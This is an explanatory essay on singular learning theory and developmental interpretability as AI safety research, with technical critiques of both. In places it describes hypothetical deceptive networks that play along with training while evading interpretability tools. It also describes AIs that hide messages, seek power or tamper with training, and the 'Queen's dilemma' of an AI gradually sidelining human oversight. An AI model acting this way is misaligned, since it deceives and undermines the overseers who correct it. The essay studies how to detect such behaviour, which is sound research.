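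SLT does well on a further axis, precision, though the reviewer warns that precise laws can fail to explain a mechanism, as scaling laws do. It does badly on another, which the reviewer calls the "two-body" problem, because alignment relates an AI to people who are confused about what they want, and SLT's theorems don't cover the people.

### Levels of understanding

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) classifies interpretability by what its tools can establish. Best-case understanding means choosing a part of a network, such as an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), and explaining what it does. Worst-case understanding means answering questions that cover every part of a single network, such as whether it contains a certain structure anywhere.

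Hubinger describes eight levels, numbered roughly from easiest to hardest. He calls a network "deceptive" if it understands its training well enough to play along with it while pursuing a different goal.

| What the tools can do | Best case | Worst case, network not deceptive | Worst case, network deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a trained network | 1 | 4 | Included in 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
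| Stay accurate when developers train against them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Developmental interpretability belongs in the middle row. Level 2 requires reliably understanding most of the main developments during training and why they happened. Hubinger's leading example of progress is the "induction bump", a sudden change early in the training of language models, when they form attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. Level 5 requires the same kind of explanation for any goal or piece of knowledge anywhere in the network. At level 7, the tools must work even when the network is trying to evade them.

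Current work meets part of level 2. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists papers on the stages of a network's development and on how attention heads specialise. Explaining selected stages and components counts as best-case understanding, but it falls well short of explaining most of what happens when a large model trains.

A dangerous structure could form in a network without noticeably changing the LLC, even though the LLC depends on all of the network's weights at once. One part of the network may become simpler while another becomes more complex, so that the two changes cancel out, or the new structure may be too small to register.

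To reach level 5, researchers would have to show that every structure of a given kind leaves a trace their tools can detect. The founding conjecture of developmental interpretability wouldn't establish this even if it were true. It covers only most of the sudden changes in training, so a dangerous structure could be among the exceptions. Some structures may also form gradually, and the conjecture doesn't cover those.

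Hubinger gives a good reason to study training. He suspects it may be the only way to find out whether a network is deceptive, because researchers might see the network planning to evade them while it is still learning how, whereas by the end of training it could be too late to detect this by inspection.

He also suggests looking for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, instead of deception itself. Tools at level 5, which are reliable only for non-deceptive networks, might then be enough to prevent deception. But this check fails if a network can become deceptive without the supposed requirement. Without such a check, the tools can't establish that a network is non-deceptive.

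### The UK institute's agenda

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, divides questions into eight areas, organised around the different ways learning can fail. It mentions local learning coefficients under training dynamics, as a way to tell phases of training apart, and under generalisation and inductive bias, as a possible predictor of sudden changes in capability or honesty. It mentions susceptibilities under scalable oversight.

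"Adversarial / Worst-Case Robustness" is a separate area that includes no questions about SLT. The institute explains that arguments about average behaviour don't give high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states with a single prompt, a poisoned training example or a carefully chosen change to the model's internal activity.

SLT's absence from this area is weak evidence of how useful it could be there. The institute sorts questions by the problem they address, and a tool for understanding training might help with robustness indirectly. One of the robustness questions has an obvious connection to SLT. Its goal is a PAC-Bayes bound on the probability that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) will still work. Wang and Yang used the learning coefficient to derive a bound of this kind, but theirs is about average loss, so someone would have to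 extend it.

Even then, the result would bound a probability, which wouldn't rule out the exceptions an attacker would look for. The question belongs to the worst-case area because of its aim, but an answer would only support a claim about the typical case.

The agenda is equally unhelpful for deciding what counts as foundational, because it groups the mathematics of learning with the theory of agency. "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations" is one of the eight areas of *Learning Theory*. Within that area, the institute even cites Pepin Lehalleur's work on when researchers can interpret a model from its final weights and when they also need its training history.

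### How developmental interpretability became "worst-case"

The Shallow Review has come out every year since 2023 and has treated developmental interpretability differently each time. The first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, listed developmental interpretability and SLT as a joint entry under "Understand existing models" and had no label for average or worst case. "Prosaic alignment" was a separate entry that meant adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Christiano uses the term much more broadly, so work outside that entry can still be prosaic in his sense.

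In 2024 the reviewers renamed prosaic alignment "iterative alignment", because they thought the people a name covers should accept it. They also moved SLT from the title of the developmental interpretability entry to "see also", and listed the entry's "target case" as pessimistic. The next edition, which Arb Research published in December 2025, puts "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" under white-box safety, the category for work that looks inside models. It lists the approach as "cognitive" and changes the target case to worst-case.

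The work's stated purpose hardly changed across the three editions, which all describe the hope of catching deceptiveness and other dangerous traits as early as possible. Other interpretability labels changed in 2025 too. Work on causal abstractions, which checks whether a network implements a particular high-level algorithm, also went from pessimistic to worst-case. Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into simpler features, went from pessimistic to average. The reviewers seem to have given more varied labels to entries that had mostly shared one, rather than discovered something new about developmental interpretability.

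The reviewers call their labels best guesses, and they spent only about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. When one researcher commented that their own agenda was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", the reviewers made the correction.

The Shallow Review borrows its three cases from Ngo but changes their meaning. Ngo's columns describe how a model behaves, while the Shallow Review's target case is the part of "the distribution over alignment difficulty" that an agenda aims to help with. In the worst case, AI systems often seek power, hide messages in their outputs and interfere with their own training, and they may be deceptive from the start. In the optimistic case, deception is hard for them and their written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers. Calling an agenda "worst-case" therefore means that it aims to help if alignment turns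 out to be very hard, not that anyone has proved something about every input or every network.

The label "average" is even easier to misread. The 2024 edition mostly uses "optimistic", and a footnote gives Ngo's term for this, "average-case". The 2025 entries go back to "average", but the methods section still defines only "optimistic-case". So an "average" label in the 2025 edition doesn't mean that the researchers average over anything.

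This explains an apparent contradiction in that edition. The reviewers also have an entry for data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. They label it behavioural and average-case, and they list Murfet and Hoogland among its researchers. The two kinds of work can use closely related measurements, since a susceptibility also describes how a network responds to a change in its data. But tracing a factual error to a bad training example is useful even if alignment is easy, while watching for deception as it forms matters most if alignment is hard. One group can reasonably do both, and the reviewers state that people and work may appear in more than one place.

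The 2024 and 2025 labels really do disagree, because both editions define the target case in the same way. Hubinger's argument supports "worst-case", since studying a network's training may be the only option left if the finished network can hide its intentions from every inspection. The reviewers' own description of the agenda is evidence against that label. The only standard alignment problem they list for it is that a system's goals may generalise badly to new situations. For reverse engineering, a worst-case agenda that tries to work out a network's internal algorithm, they also list the problem of a superintelligence fooling its supervisors.

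"Pessimistic" is probably the better label for now. The plan depends on a period when a dangerous tendency has begun to form but the network can't yet hide it. In the reviewers' worst case, there may be no such period, because a network could be deceptive from the start or interfere with the training process that researchers are watching.

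## Is this foundational mathematics applied to prosaic deep learning?

The description fits the two programmes together fairly well, but neither of them separately. SLT is foundational because it is basic mathematics of learning, and most of it is not specific to deep learning. Developmental interpretability is prosaic in Christiano's sense because it takes roughly today's training methods as given. People disagree about how much it needs SLT's mathematics.

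Timaeus has described its work both ways. In February 2024, it wanted to lay theoretical and empirical foundations for a science of deep learning. A year later, it planned to focus on techniques that could improve the safety of current and near-future frontier models. Proponents see no conflict, because they think today's alignment methods won't become reliable without a better theory of training.

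### Why alignment might need a theory of training

Developers mostly align a model by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, people's ratings or judgements based on a written constitution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that all these techniques work by changing the data distribution the model effectively trains on. Hoogland similarly wrote that alignment and capabilities work now share their methods. If the data shape a network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does in new situations, then a theory of both steps would explain what alignment training does.

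The two solutions from the free energy example show what SLT might contribute. Suppose the accurate solution is the behaviour developers want, with all its exceptions, and the simpler one is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers. The data specify the right behaviour perfectly, since it has the lowest loss, but a Bayesian learner would still favour the shortcut until it had seen about 248,000 samples. Developers could therefore specify exactly the behaviour they want and get a simplified version of it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone may make this worse, because compression also trades accuracy for simplicity.

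This argument assumes that gradient descent favours roughly the same solutions as the posterior, which no theorem guarantees. A bias towards simplicity can also be helpful. In the experiment that the paper cites as its main evidence, small networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, and only later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training tasks.

A theory of training is not necessarily a theory of alignment, even though the two share methods. Developers could learn from it how to produce a certain behaviour without learning which behaviour to produce. Resolution concedes this limit, saying that SLT might provide the "knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not the settings.

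The same theory could also help developers build more capable models, a risk Murfet discussed on AXRP in 2024. SLT might do harm if progress in capabilities stalled for lack of a theoretical insight that SLT could supply. If progress needed no such insight, dangerous systems would arrive anyway and SLT would add little to the danger. Murfet thought the evidence favoured the second possibility, since capabilities had advanced with essentially no theory, and said he would reconsider if they hit a plateau that theory could help them get past. He also suspected that alignment was a different kind of problem. In his view, deep learning worked because it was in some sense easy, so its success is a poor reason to expect that the same trial and error will solve alignment.

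Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to argue against the view that trial and error is enough. Tinkering produced the early engines, but accidents multiplied as engineers raised temperatures and pressures, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is reasonable but not very reassuring, because the accidents came before the theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also take seriously the objection that nobody will ever understand networks well enough. They point to the structure that interpretability researchers have already found in large language models, but admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

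### If advanced AI isn't built by deep learning

All of SLT's theorems would still hold without deep learning. Most of the theoretical work has been on models other than neural networks, including matrix factorisation, graphical models and latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that sorts documents into topics. Statisticians also use Watanabe's information criterion for ordinary model comparison.

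Murfet and his student Will Troiani have applied SLT to Turing machines, the abstract computers that logicians use to define computation. A program's simplicity is usually measured by its length, but when its execution involves some randomness, the learning coefficient also favours programs that still work after small errors. A cake recipe that says "bake for 31 minutes at 183 degrees" is short, but it fails in an oven that runs hot. A longer recipe that tells the cook to check the middle with a skewer is more likely to work. Murfet says the setting isn't meant as a direct model of neural networks, though he speculates that they may have a similar bias. Some networks contain backup attention heads that take over when another head fails.

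SLT needs a model with adjustable parameters and something like Bayesian learning from data, so it would not apply to an AI whose knowledge programmers wrote by hand.

Developmental interpretability depends on a training run and on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The methods might carry over to other systems that learn gradually, but not to an AI that engineers assembled from finished parts. Even within deep learning, outsiders can't follow a model's development if the company that trained it keeps the checkpoints private.

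This dependence is strongest in the programme's most ambitious form. In one branch of logic, a program is equivalent to a record of its construction from basic pieces by fixed rules. By analogy, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* suggests that we might read the "program" inside a trained network partly from its sequence of phase transitions, with each transition acting as one step of construction. This approach can't work for a system that didn't develop through such transitions.

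### Does the work need a theory of agency or values?

SLT takes the loss as given and describes how a learner responds to it. This is less obvious in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its actions affect what data it sees next, so the samples no longer come from one fixed distribution. In 2025, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues identified this as a further challenge for any foundational approach. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of it.

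They replace the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. The probability of each policy after *n* episodes is then proportional to

prior × exp(−n × estimated regret)

Suppose two policies start out equally probable and have estimated regrets of 0.1 and 0.2. After 50 episodes, the better policy is about 148 (*e*⁵) times as probable as the other.

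An older version of the agent may have collected the episodes used to estimate regret, so the estimate has to reweight them. If the policy under evaluation is three times as likely as the older one to take the recorded actions, the episode counts three times. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the environment works, because the environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, which cancels out. Elliott and colleagues prove that the LLC of the regret then takes the place of the LLC of the loss in Watanabe's formula.

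The result covers agents without needing a theory of agency. It treats an "agent" as a family of policies with adjustable parameters and takes the reward as given. The theorem does not address whether a policy has goals or whether the reward reflects what anyone wants.

Researchers can also use developmental interpretability to detect a change in a network without a theory of values, but they need some account of values to decide whether the change is bad. In Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", for example, a superhuman AI learns from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor, and gradually sidelines people without ever openly contradicting them. Researchers might notice when the network learned this pattern. To treat it as a danger, rather than as an accurate belief about human error, they would need to know what meaningful human oversight consists of, which they can't learn from an LLC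 curve.

### Trained networks or idealised agents?

SLT's central object is an idealised learner rather than an idealised agent. It has a posterior over all possible parameter settings, which no computer could calculate exactly for a large network, and in the original theory it only makes predictions. Developmental interpretability, by contrast, studies actual networks.

Elliott and colleagues connected the mathematics to deep learning by working out the theory for the ideal learner, deriving a prediction about real training and testing it. They predicted that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, they trained an agent to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

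The agent went through three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability. Then it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. At each transition, regret fell sharply while the estimated LLC rose. The first-stage agent would often have looked competent to someone who watched only the episodes with cheese in the corner.

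This is fairly literally foundational mathematics applied to deep learning. The theorem covers any analytically parameterised family of policies, and the experiment uses ordinary gradient-based training. The theorem doesn't guarantee the experimental result, because it describes an ideal learner, which the paper treats as a partial model of real training. The paper takes the agreement between the theorem and the experiment as evidence for that model.

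### Theories that start from the agent

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also rests on a mathematical theory of learning, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) aims to create a general theory of intelligent agents and starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's simplified model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world, gives more prior probability to worlds that shorter programs describe, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and most of the agenda concerns what to change about it.

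One problem is irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps. A learner that predicts tomorrow's weather wrongly can try again the next day, but an agent that jumps off a cliff learns nothing further. Standard guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude such actions. Elliott and colleagues avoid the problem because every episode has a fixed maximum length and the next one starts afresh, so the worst move ruins only one episode. That is sensible for their cheese gridworld, but an AI acting in the world has only one episode.

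Another problem is value ontology. AIXI's rewards depend only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. This problem doesn't arise in SLT, which doesn't address what a learner cares about.

The two theories also define simplicity differently. AIXI gives more weight to short programs, while singular learning theory gives more weight to solutions that occupy a lot of parameter space, as measured by the learning coefficient. The Turing machine example shows that the two criteria can differ.

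AIXI performs as well as possible on average over all the worlds it considers, but we live in only one, so Kosoy asks for guarantees that hold in each world separately. SLT's formulas concern one true distribution at a time, so they provide this kind of result for prediction, though not for action.

Agent foundations is even further from prosaic deep learning. The projects that Gillen lists for Resolution's team are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. None of them depends on how anyone trains a network, so, like SLT's theorems, they would still apply if people stopped using deep learning.

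### Interpretability without a theory of learning

In circuit-level interpretability, researchers search a trained network for a circuit, a small group of connected components that carries out a task, such as working out who received the gift in a sentence about giving. They can test their explanation by switching the components off. But they usually have no theory of why training produced this circuit rather than another, or of how it will behave when the data change.

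Part of the hope for developmental interpretability in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* is practical. If researchers know when a structure formed and in which weights, they know where to apply their other tools, so safety checks would take less work. The paper also borrows an argument from biology. Every mouse is unique, but all mice have the same organs in the same arrangement, and without such regularities there could be no science of mice. Interpretability likewise needs different networks to develop similar structures. Statistical physics already has a theory of why very different materials behave alike at certain phase transitions, and whether it applies to networks is one of the programme's research questions.

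Developmental interpretability therefore differs from circuit work more in ambition than in subject. Both programmes are prosaic in Christiano's sense, and they study the same networks. Circuit work doesn't need a theorem about learning, but without one, developmental interpretability would be doing what others had already suggested. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, commenting on the founding document, pointed to an earlier proposal to apply any interpretability method to several checkpoints instead of only the last. Hoogland replied that developmental interpretability differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

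### A possible bridge

Kosoy reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023. She called it one of the most interesting agendas in alignment because it is an attempt to understand deep learning directly, using a powerful mathematical tool, and it balances theory and experiment well. She thought it might grow into "a bridge between theoretical and empirical research agendas".

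This is a compliment from someone with high standards for theory, but it is about what the programme might become. Kosoy's example of what the bridge could lead to is her own agenda. When Murfet first read the alignment literature, her work seemed to him as far from statistical learning theory as Garrabrant's did.

Her reservations suggest two gaps between the theory and deep learning. She wanted to know how ideal Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent, or to some other algorithm a computer can run, and what is special about neural networks among singular models. SLT's generality helps it stay relevant if deep learning is replaced, but it is a weakness here, because a theory of all singular models doesn't explain why transformers work so much better than most others.

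She also doubted that phase transitions should be the programme's central object, and thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation was important enough to take their place. If the resulting theory were universal, it might even help to infer human values. Human behaviour comes from human values through a learning process, so someone who knew how learning generalises might be able to work backwards from the behaviour to the values. This would connect SLT to the problems studied in agent foundations, but nobody has developed the approach yet.

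John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the document undersold phase transitions. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to see where it is heading, but that their extrapolations suddenly fail at a transition, so transitions are what matter for safety. He and Kosoy could both be right, since Wentworth was talking about when to watch a network and Kosoy about what a theory should explain. Wentworth's argument assumes that slow changes are visible from outside. Murfet noted in the same discussion that a network's performance lags behind its internal transitions, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

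### Does the work avoid the hard problems?

Some alignment researchers think that prosaic work mostly addresses problems that are easy to study in today's networks, and that the results may not matter once the rest of the problem has changed. On this view, better mathematics only helps researchers study those same problems more effectively.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains perhaps the best argument for this position. For any aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because we don't understand how it works and few of the possible designs are aligned. A theory of learning that leaves out agency would not resolve this dilemma. Gillen likewise believes that people need a fundamentally different understanding of minds before they can safely build superintelligence.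 Gillen has also made clear that the agent foundations team's move to Resolution is not an endorsement of all the other work there.

Murfet replies that SLT directly addresses one of the hard problems. He agrees with Nate Soares of MIRI that capabilities may generalise further than alignment, and that this is the core technical difficulty. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal of the world, and a network may learn them so deeply that they survive almost any change in its data. The good behaviour that developers add late in training may be much shallower, so it could break when the network moves from training to deployment, while the capabilities remain intact. Which patterns a network learns deeply is a question about learning, and a theory of agency alone wouldn't answer it.

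This is a good but limited reply. AXRP host Daniel Filan said it wasn't obvious to him how SLT would solve the problem, and Murfet called his own answer a motivating story without much support yet. Murfet hoped to develop new quantities, alongside the learning coefficient, that would measure how well a structure withstands changes in the data.

The reply also addresses only part of the critics' concerns. Gillen wants to predict how a superintelligence will behave after extensive learning, self-modification and interaction with other agents. SLT is relevant to the learning, but its theorems don't describe self-modification or interaction with other agents, so calling the work "foundational" is misleading if it suggests that they do.

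### Is the mathematics decorative?

The opposite complaint is that the experiments are good but don't need the theorems. Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published on estimating the learning coefficient, makes a version of it in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He admires several of Timaeus's results, including measurements of how networks respond to changes in their training data, but denies that they are "properly SLT results". He thinks they rely on standard links between information theory, thermodynamics and Bayesian learning, and would make just as much sense if singularities had nothing to do with how large networks behave. He would prefer to describe what the experiments measure in physicists' terms, such as free energy and heat capacity.

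If he is right, developmental interpretability is still mathematics applied to deep learning, but it would rest on statistical physics rather than on Watanabe's theorems about singularities, which would be a special case that large networks may never reach.

Murfet concedes part of this. He pointed out on AXRP that the LLC has a sensible meaning without any link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, because it describes how the loss changes when the weights are perturbed. He expects the missing proofs to seem rather academic if the measurements keep matching the structures that other methods find. This is a good defense of the measurements, but it also makes the theorems less necessary to them.

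The theory has still been useful in practice. Without it, researchers would have much less reason to trust the LLC estimates they track during training. They estimate the LLC by sampling settings near the trained one, and they can check the method against exact values that the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived for deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. Murfet's colleagues found that their estimates were fairly accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also use the theory to determine which adjustments to the sampling procedure are legitimate.

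A prediction made in advance would be a stronger answer, and the cheese experiment provides one. But someone unfamiliar with SLT might also have guessed that an agent learns crude policies before precise ones. The theory adds a specific way to measure "crude", and Vaintrob could accept the measurement while doubting that singularities explain it.

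## Do the theorems describe networks trained in practice?

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners with unlimited data, while real networks are trained by gradient descent on finite datasets. Critics have attacked both differences, but the best-known objection doesn't depend on either. It is that the theorems might not explain why networks generalise even if networks did learn by Bayes' rule.

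### The polynomial objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) notes that we should expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do very badly on new points, yet a neural network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new images. Redundant weights don't explain the difference, because a network can often fit the training images together with randomly labelled test images, so it can express many functions that fit the training data and generalise badly. Skalse concludes that the network must be biased towards simple functions.

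The explanation people had drawn from SLT was that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, and that a low λ means a simple function. Skalse accepts the first claim and denies the second. The counterexample is a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree up to four. Each of the five coefficients is the product of its own group of between one and five parameters. The only data point is *x* = 1, *y* = 1, which both the constant 1 and *x*⁴ fit. The constant is the more natural guess, but Skalse arranged the groups so that more directions in parameter space leave *x*⁴ unchanged, and concluded that *x*⁴ has the lower λ.

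Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ. The two are equal, because each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, giving every polynomial λ = 5/2. The extra freedom around *x*⁴ affects only the multiplicity. But the argument doesn't depend on this example. A machine that computes *a*³ + *bx*⁴ has λ = 1 if the true function is the constant 1 and λ = 2/3 if it is *x*⁴, because the loss is very flat in *a* near *a* = 0. More of its parameter space therefore lies very close to *x*⁴ than very close to 1.

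Skalse concludes that a learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting produces, and that SLT abstracts away from both. This is slightly too strong, since the learning coefficient λ is calculated from both. But the theorems hold for badly designed learners as well as good ones, so they can't explain what makes neural networks good learners.

### What Skalse and Murfet agreed on

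Murfet answered that people confuse two questions. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise. The other is why neural networks, among all such models, do so on the data people care about. He thought SLT came close to settling how it is possible, leaving aside doubts about the infinite-data limit, the use of a posterior in place of gradient descent, and Watanabe's variance condition, but was far from settling why networks do it. The only results specific to networks were values or bounds of λ for a few simple kinds of network. In his view, SLT had at least reduced the problem to why networks trained on natural data have low values of *L*₀, λ and ν.

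Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and neither disputed the other's technical claims. They agreed that SLT was promising for phase transitions. Murfet saw its value, at that point, in understanding these and emergent structure. He also accepted that introductory posts had misled readers, and said he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed SLT had somehow explained why networks generalise.

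They still differed about what is worth studying. Skalse would rather investigate which functions a network's parameters tend to produce, and thinks classical theory already explains generalisation with unlimited data. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in SLT's favour that it describes the average case and not just the worst case. This is an advantage over the classical bounds, which have to hold for every distribution, but Skalse's question about small datasets remains open.

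Other defenders objected that the polynomial machine is atypical. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four. The spare unit can take many settings without changing the output, but this freedom disappears if fitting the data takes all four units. So in networks, simpler functions should tend to have a lower λ. Skalse agreed that they almost certainly do and that the polynomial example was pathological. But this is an extra assumption about networks, and measurements can contradict it. Anish Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* mentions a test on sine waves in which a wide network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a linear model meant to generalise. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the free energy formula, which ranks solutions within one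 model. It does mean that a low LLC doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives how one kind of gradient descent samples from a Bayesian posterior. Each step computes the gradient on the whole dataset, shrinks the weights slightly, and adds random noise that is equally strong in every direction. If the steps are tiny and training runs long enough, the probability of finding the network at any parameter setting matches the posterior. The amount of shrinking and the noise level determine the prior.

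Ordinary training differs in three ways. Its noise comes from computing each gradient on a random batch of examples, so the strength of the noise varies with direction and location. Many developers use adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Training also usually stops long before it could have explored the whole space of possible weights.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains why the noise matters even when it is very weak. A ball in the higher of two valleys stays there for ever if nothing shakes it, but with slight shaking it eventually crosses the ridge and spends nearly all its time in the lower valley. So the result can depend on whether the noise is removed before or after waiting for ever. The wait tends to grow exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by the strength of the noise. If that ratio is 10, the wait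 is on the order of *e*¹⁰, or 22,000 steps. Halving the noise raises it to *e*²⁰, or 485 million.

Skalse nevertheless considered the gap small, citing earlier experiments in which gradient descent behaved roughly like picking at random from all the reasonably small parameter settings that fit the data. Skalse added that changing the optimiser usually affects generalisation much less than changing the architecture. Murfet thought the gap was bigger. Vaintrob, in the same discussion, called it much more important than many people realise, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so training should occasionally find it, and asked whether it does so more often than the theory predicts.

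In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compared gradient descent with the Bayesian posterior on a very simple task. They trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the trained networks into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the networks with its share of the approximate posterior. One cluster had a larger share of the networks than of the posterior. They attribute the difference to accessibility, meaning that gradient descent can't easily reach some of the good regions. After a correction based on λ, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (it is zero for identical distributions).

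This gives some support to both sides, since there was a gap and a fairly simple formula closed it. However, the formula contains an adjustable length scale, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose for its fit to the solutions that gradient descent had found. Their theory also assumes that training approximately reaches a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover Adam. In the image classifier ResNet18, they found that the distance the weights had moved grew as training time to the power 0.004, so ten times as much training would move them only about 1% farther. A network that has slowed down this much won't visit distant regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

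Much current work avoids the problem by starting from the weights that training found. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), researchers treat the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as one of the competing solutions in a Bayesian model. They don't need to assume anything about how training reached that point, but they lose the theory's prediction of where training will go next. Elliott and colleagues say experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they call its relation to the stages of ordinary training conjectural.

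### Is there ever enough data?

Vaintrob's main objection would stand even if training were perfectly Bayesian. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the free energy formula is right given enough data, but argues that a large network may need more data than anyone could obtain. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. If it doubled with every ten parameters, for example, a network with only a thousand parameters would need about 10³⁰ samples.

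Convergence can be slow even with two parameters. When *K* = *a*²*b*², the perfect settings form two lines that cross at the origin, and the posterior concentrates there as the number of samples grows. At 10,000 samples, only about 18% of the posterior lies where *a* and *b* are both between −0.1 and 0.1, and at a million samples only 42% does.

He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. In the strip example, *K* = (*u* + *v*)² and λ = 1/2. Adding one millionth of (*u* − *v*)² turns the strip into a long, narrow bowl and raises λ to 1. Almost any small imperfection in the architecture or the data has this effect. Exact redundancies such as the rescaling of ReLU units survive, but Vaintrob considers them minor compared with the effects researchers measure.

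But a learner needs about a million samples to detect the extra term in this example. With 10,000, it behaves almost exactly as if λ were still 1/2. Near-singularities can therefore matter a great deal in practice, even when the limiting theorem gives the λ of a regular model.

Vaintrob doesn't regard these general points as decisive, because worst-case estimates often don't matter. He puts more weight on two examples. The first is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Vaintrob cites an analysis using mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect. The analysis predicts that each hidden unit's weights in a Bayesian-trained network are approximately a random draw from one fixed distribution. Every unit contributes a noisy answer, and the noise averages out. Experiments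 agreed with the predicted distribution.

The free energy is then roughly a fixed amount per hidden unit, and no single singularity determines it. That amount comes from a numerical integral and, unlike λ, isn't rational. The mean-field prediction holds while the number of samples is less than some exponential function of the number of units, so a wide network may never reach the singular regime.

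The other example is a model that multiplies two smaller matrices to approximate a larger one, as in the ratings table. The larger matrix's singular values measure how much each hidden factor matters. SLT's formula works well if some of these values are exactly zero and *n* is much larger than 1/*s*², where *s* is the smallest of the rest. But in weight matrices from real networks, the *i*-th largest value is roughly *i*^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 1,000th and 1,001st values are both about 0.063, which makes 1/*s*² about 251 for either one. We then can't treat the first thousand values as important and the rest as zero, because *n* would have to be far above 251 to detect the 1,000th and far below 251 to miss the 1,001st.

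No other cut-off leaves a useful gap either, and Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He left out much of the calculation, so this is hard to check. He also suggests that the example could mislead, because the few singular values that don't follow the power law may be the important ones, or because matrix factorisation may be a poor model of how networks learn.

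### Calling the measurements thermodynamic

Failures like these are why Vaintrob prefers physicists' terms for what the experiments measure. The analogy behind those terms predates developmental interpretability. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) matched sample size with inverse temperature and defined a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity. A physicist can measure a kettle's heat capacity at any temperature without knowing what happens near absolute zero. Similarly, an LLC estimate describes the loss at one particular scale, whether or not there is a singularity. In the strip example, the correct estimate would be about 1/2 at 10,000 samples and about 1 at a billion.

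This can be tested, because if a singularity governs the measurement, the estimate should stabilize as the effective temperature falls. Vaintrob says that in the regimes of interest the estimate doesn't even approximately follow SLT's prediction.

Murfet had answered a similar worry from Skalse in 2023. He regards it as an empirical question whether an asymptotic formula holds at a given *n*, and said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small *n* in a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that stores more features than it has dimensions. He left open whether the formula would be useful for large language models. This is a fair answer to the general argument about exponential sample sizes, but it doesn't address Vaintrob's claim that the formula fails in his two examples. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies SLT to Turing machines, also predicts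 that the formula's lower-order terms will matter and treats λ as only a starting point.

### Tests on toy models

Toy models are useful here because researchers can train hundreds of copies and sometimes know the right answer in advance. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of networks that multiply two matrices, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a rank *r* between 1 and 100. Geometry gives

λ = 100r − 0.5r²

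The fitted curve had the terms 87.3*r* − 0.43*r*², so its shape was right but its coefficients were about 13% too small. The rank was exact in this experiment, so this is the kind of case where Vaintrob would expect SLT to succeed.

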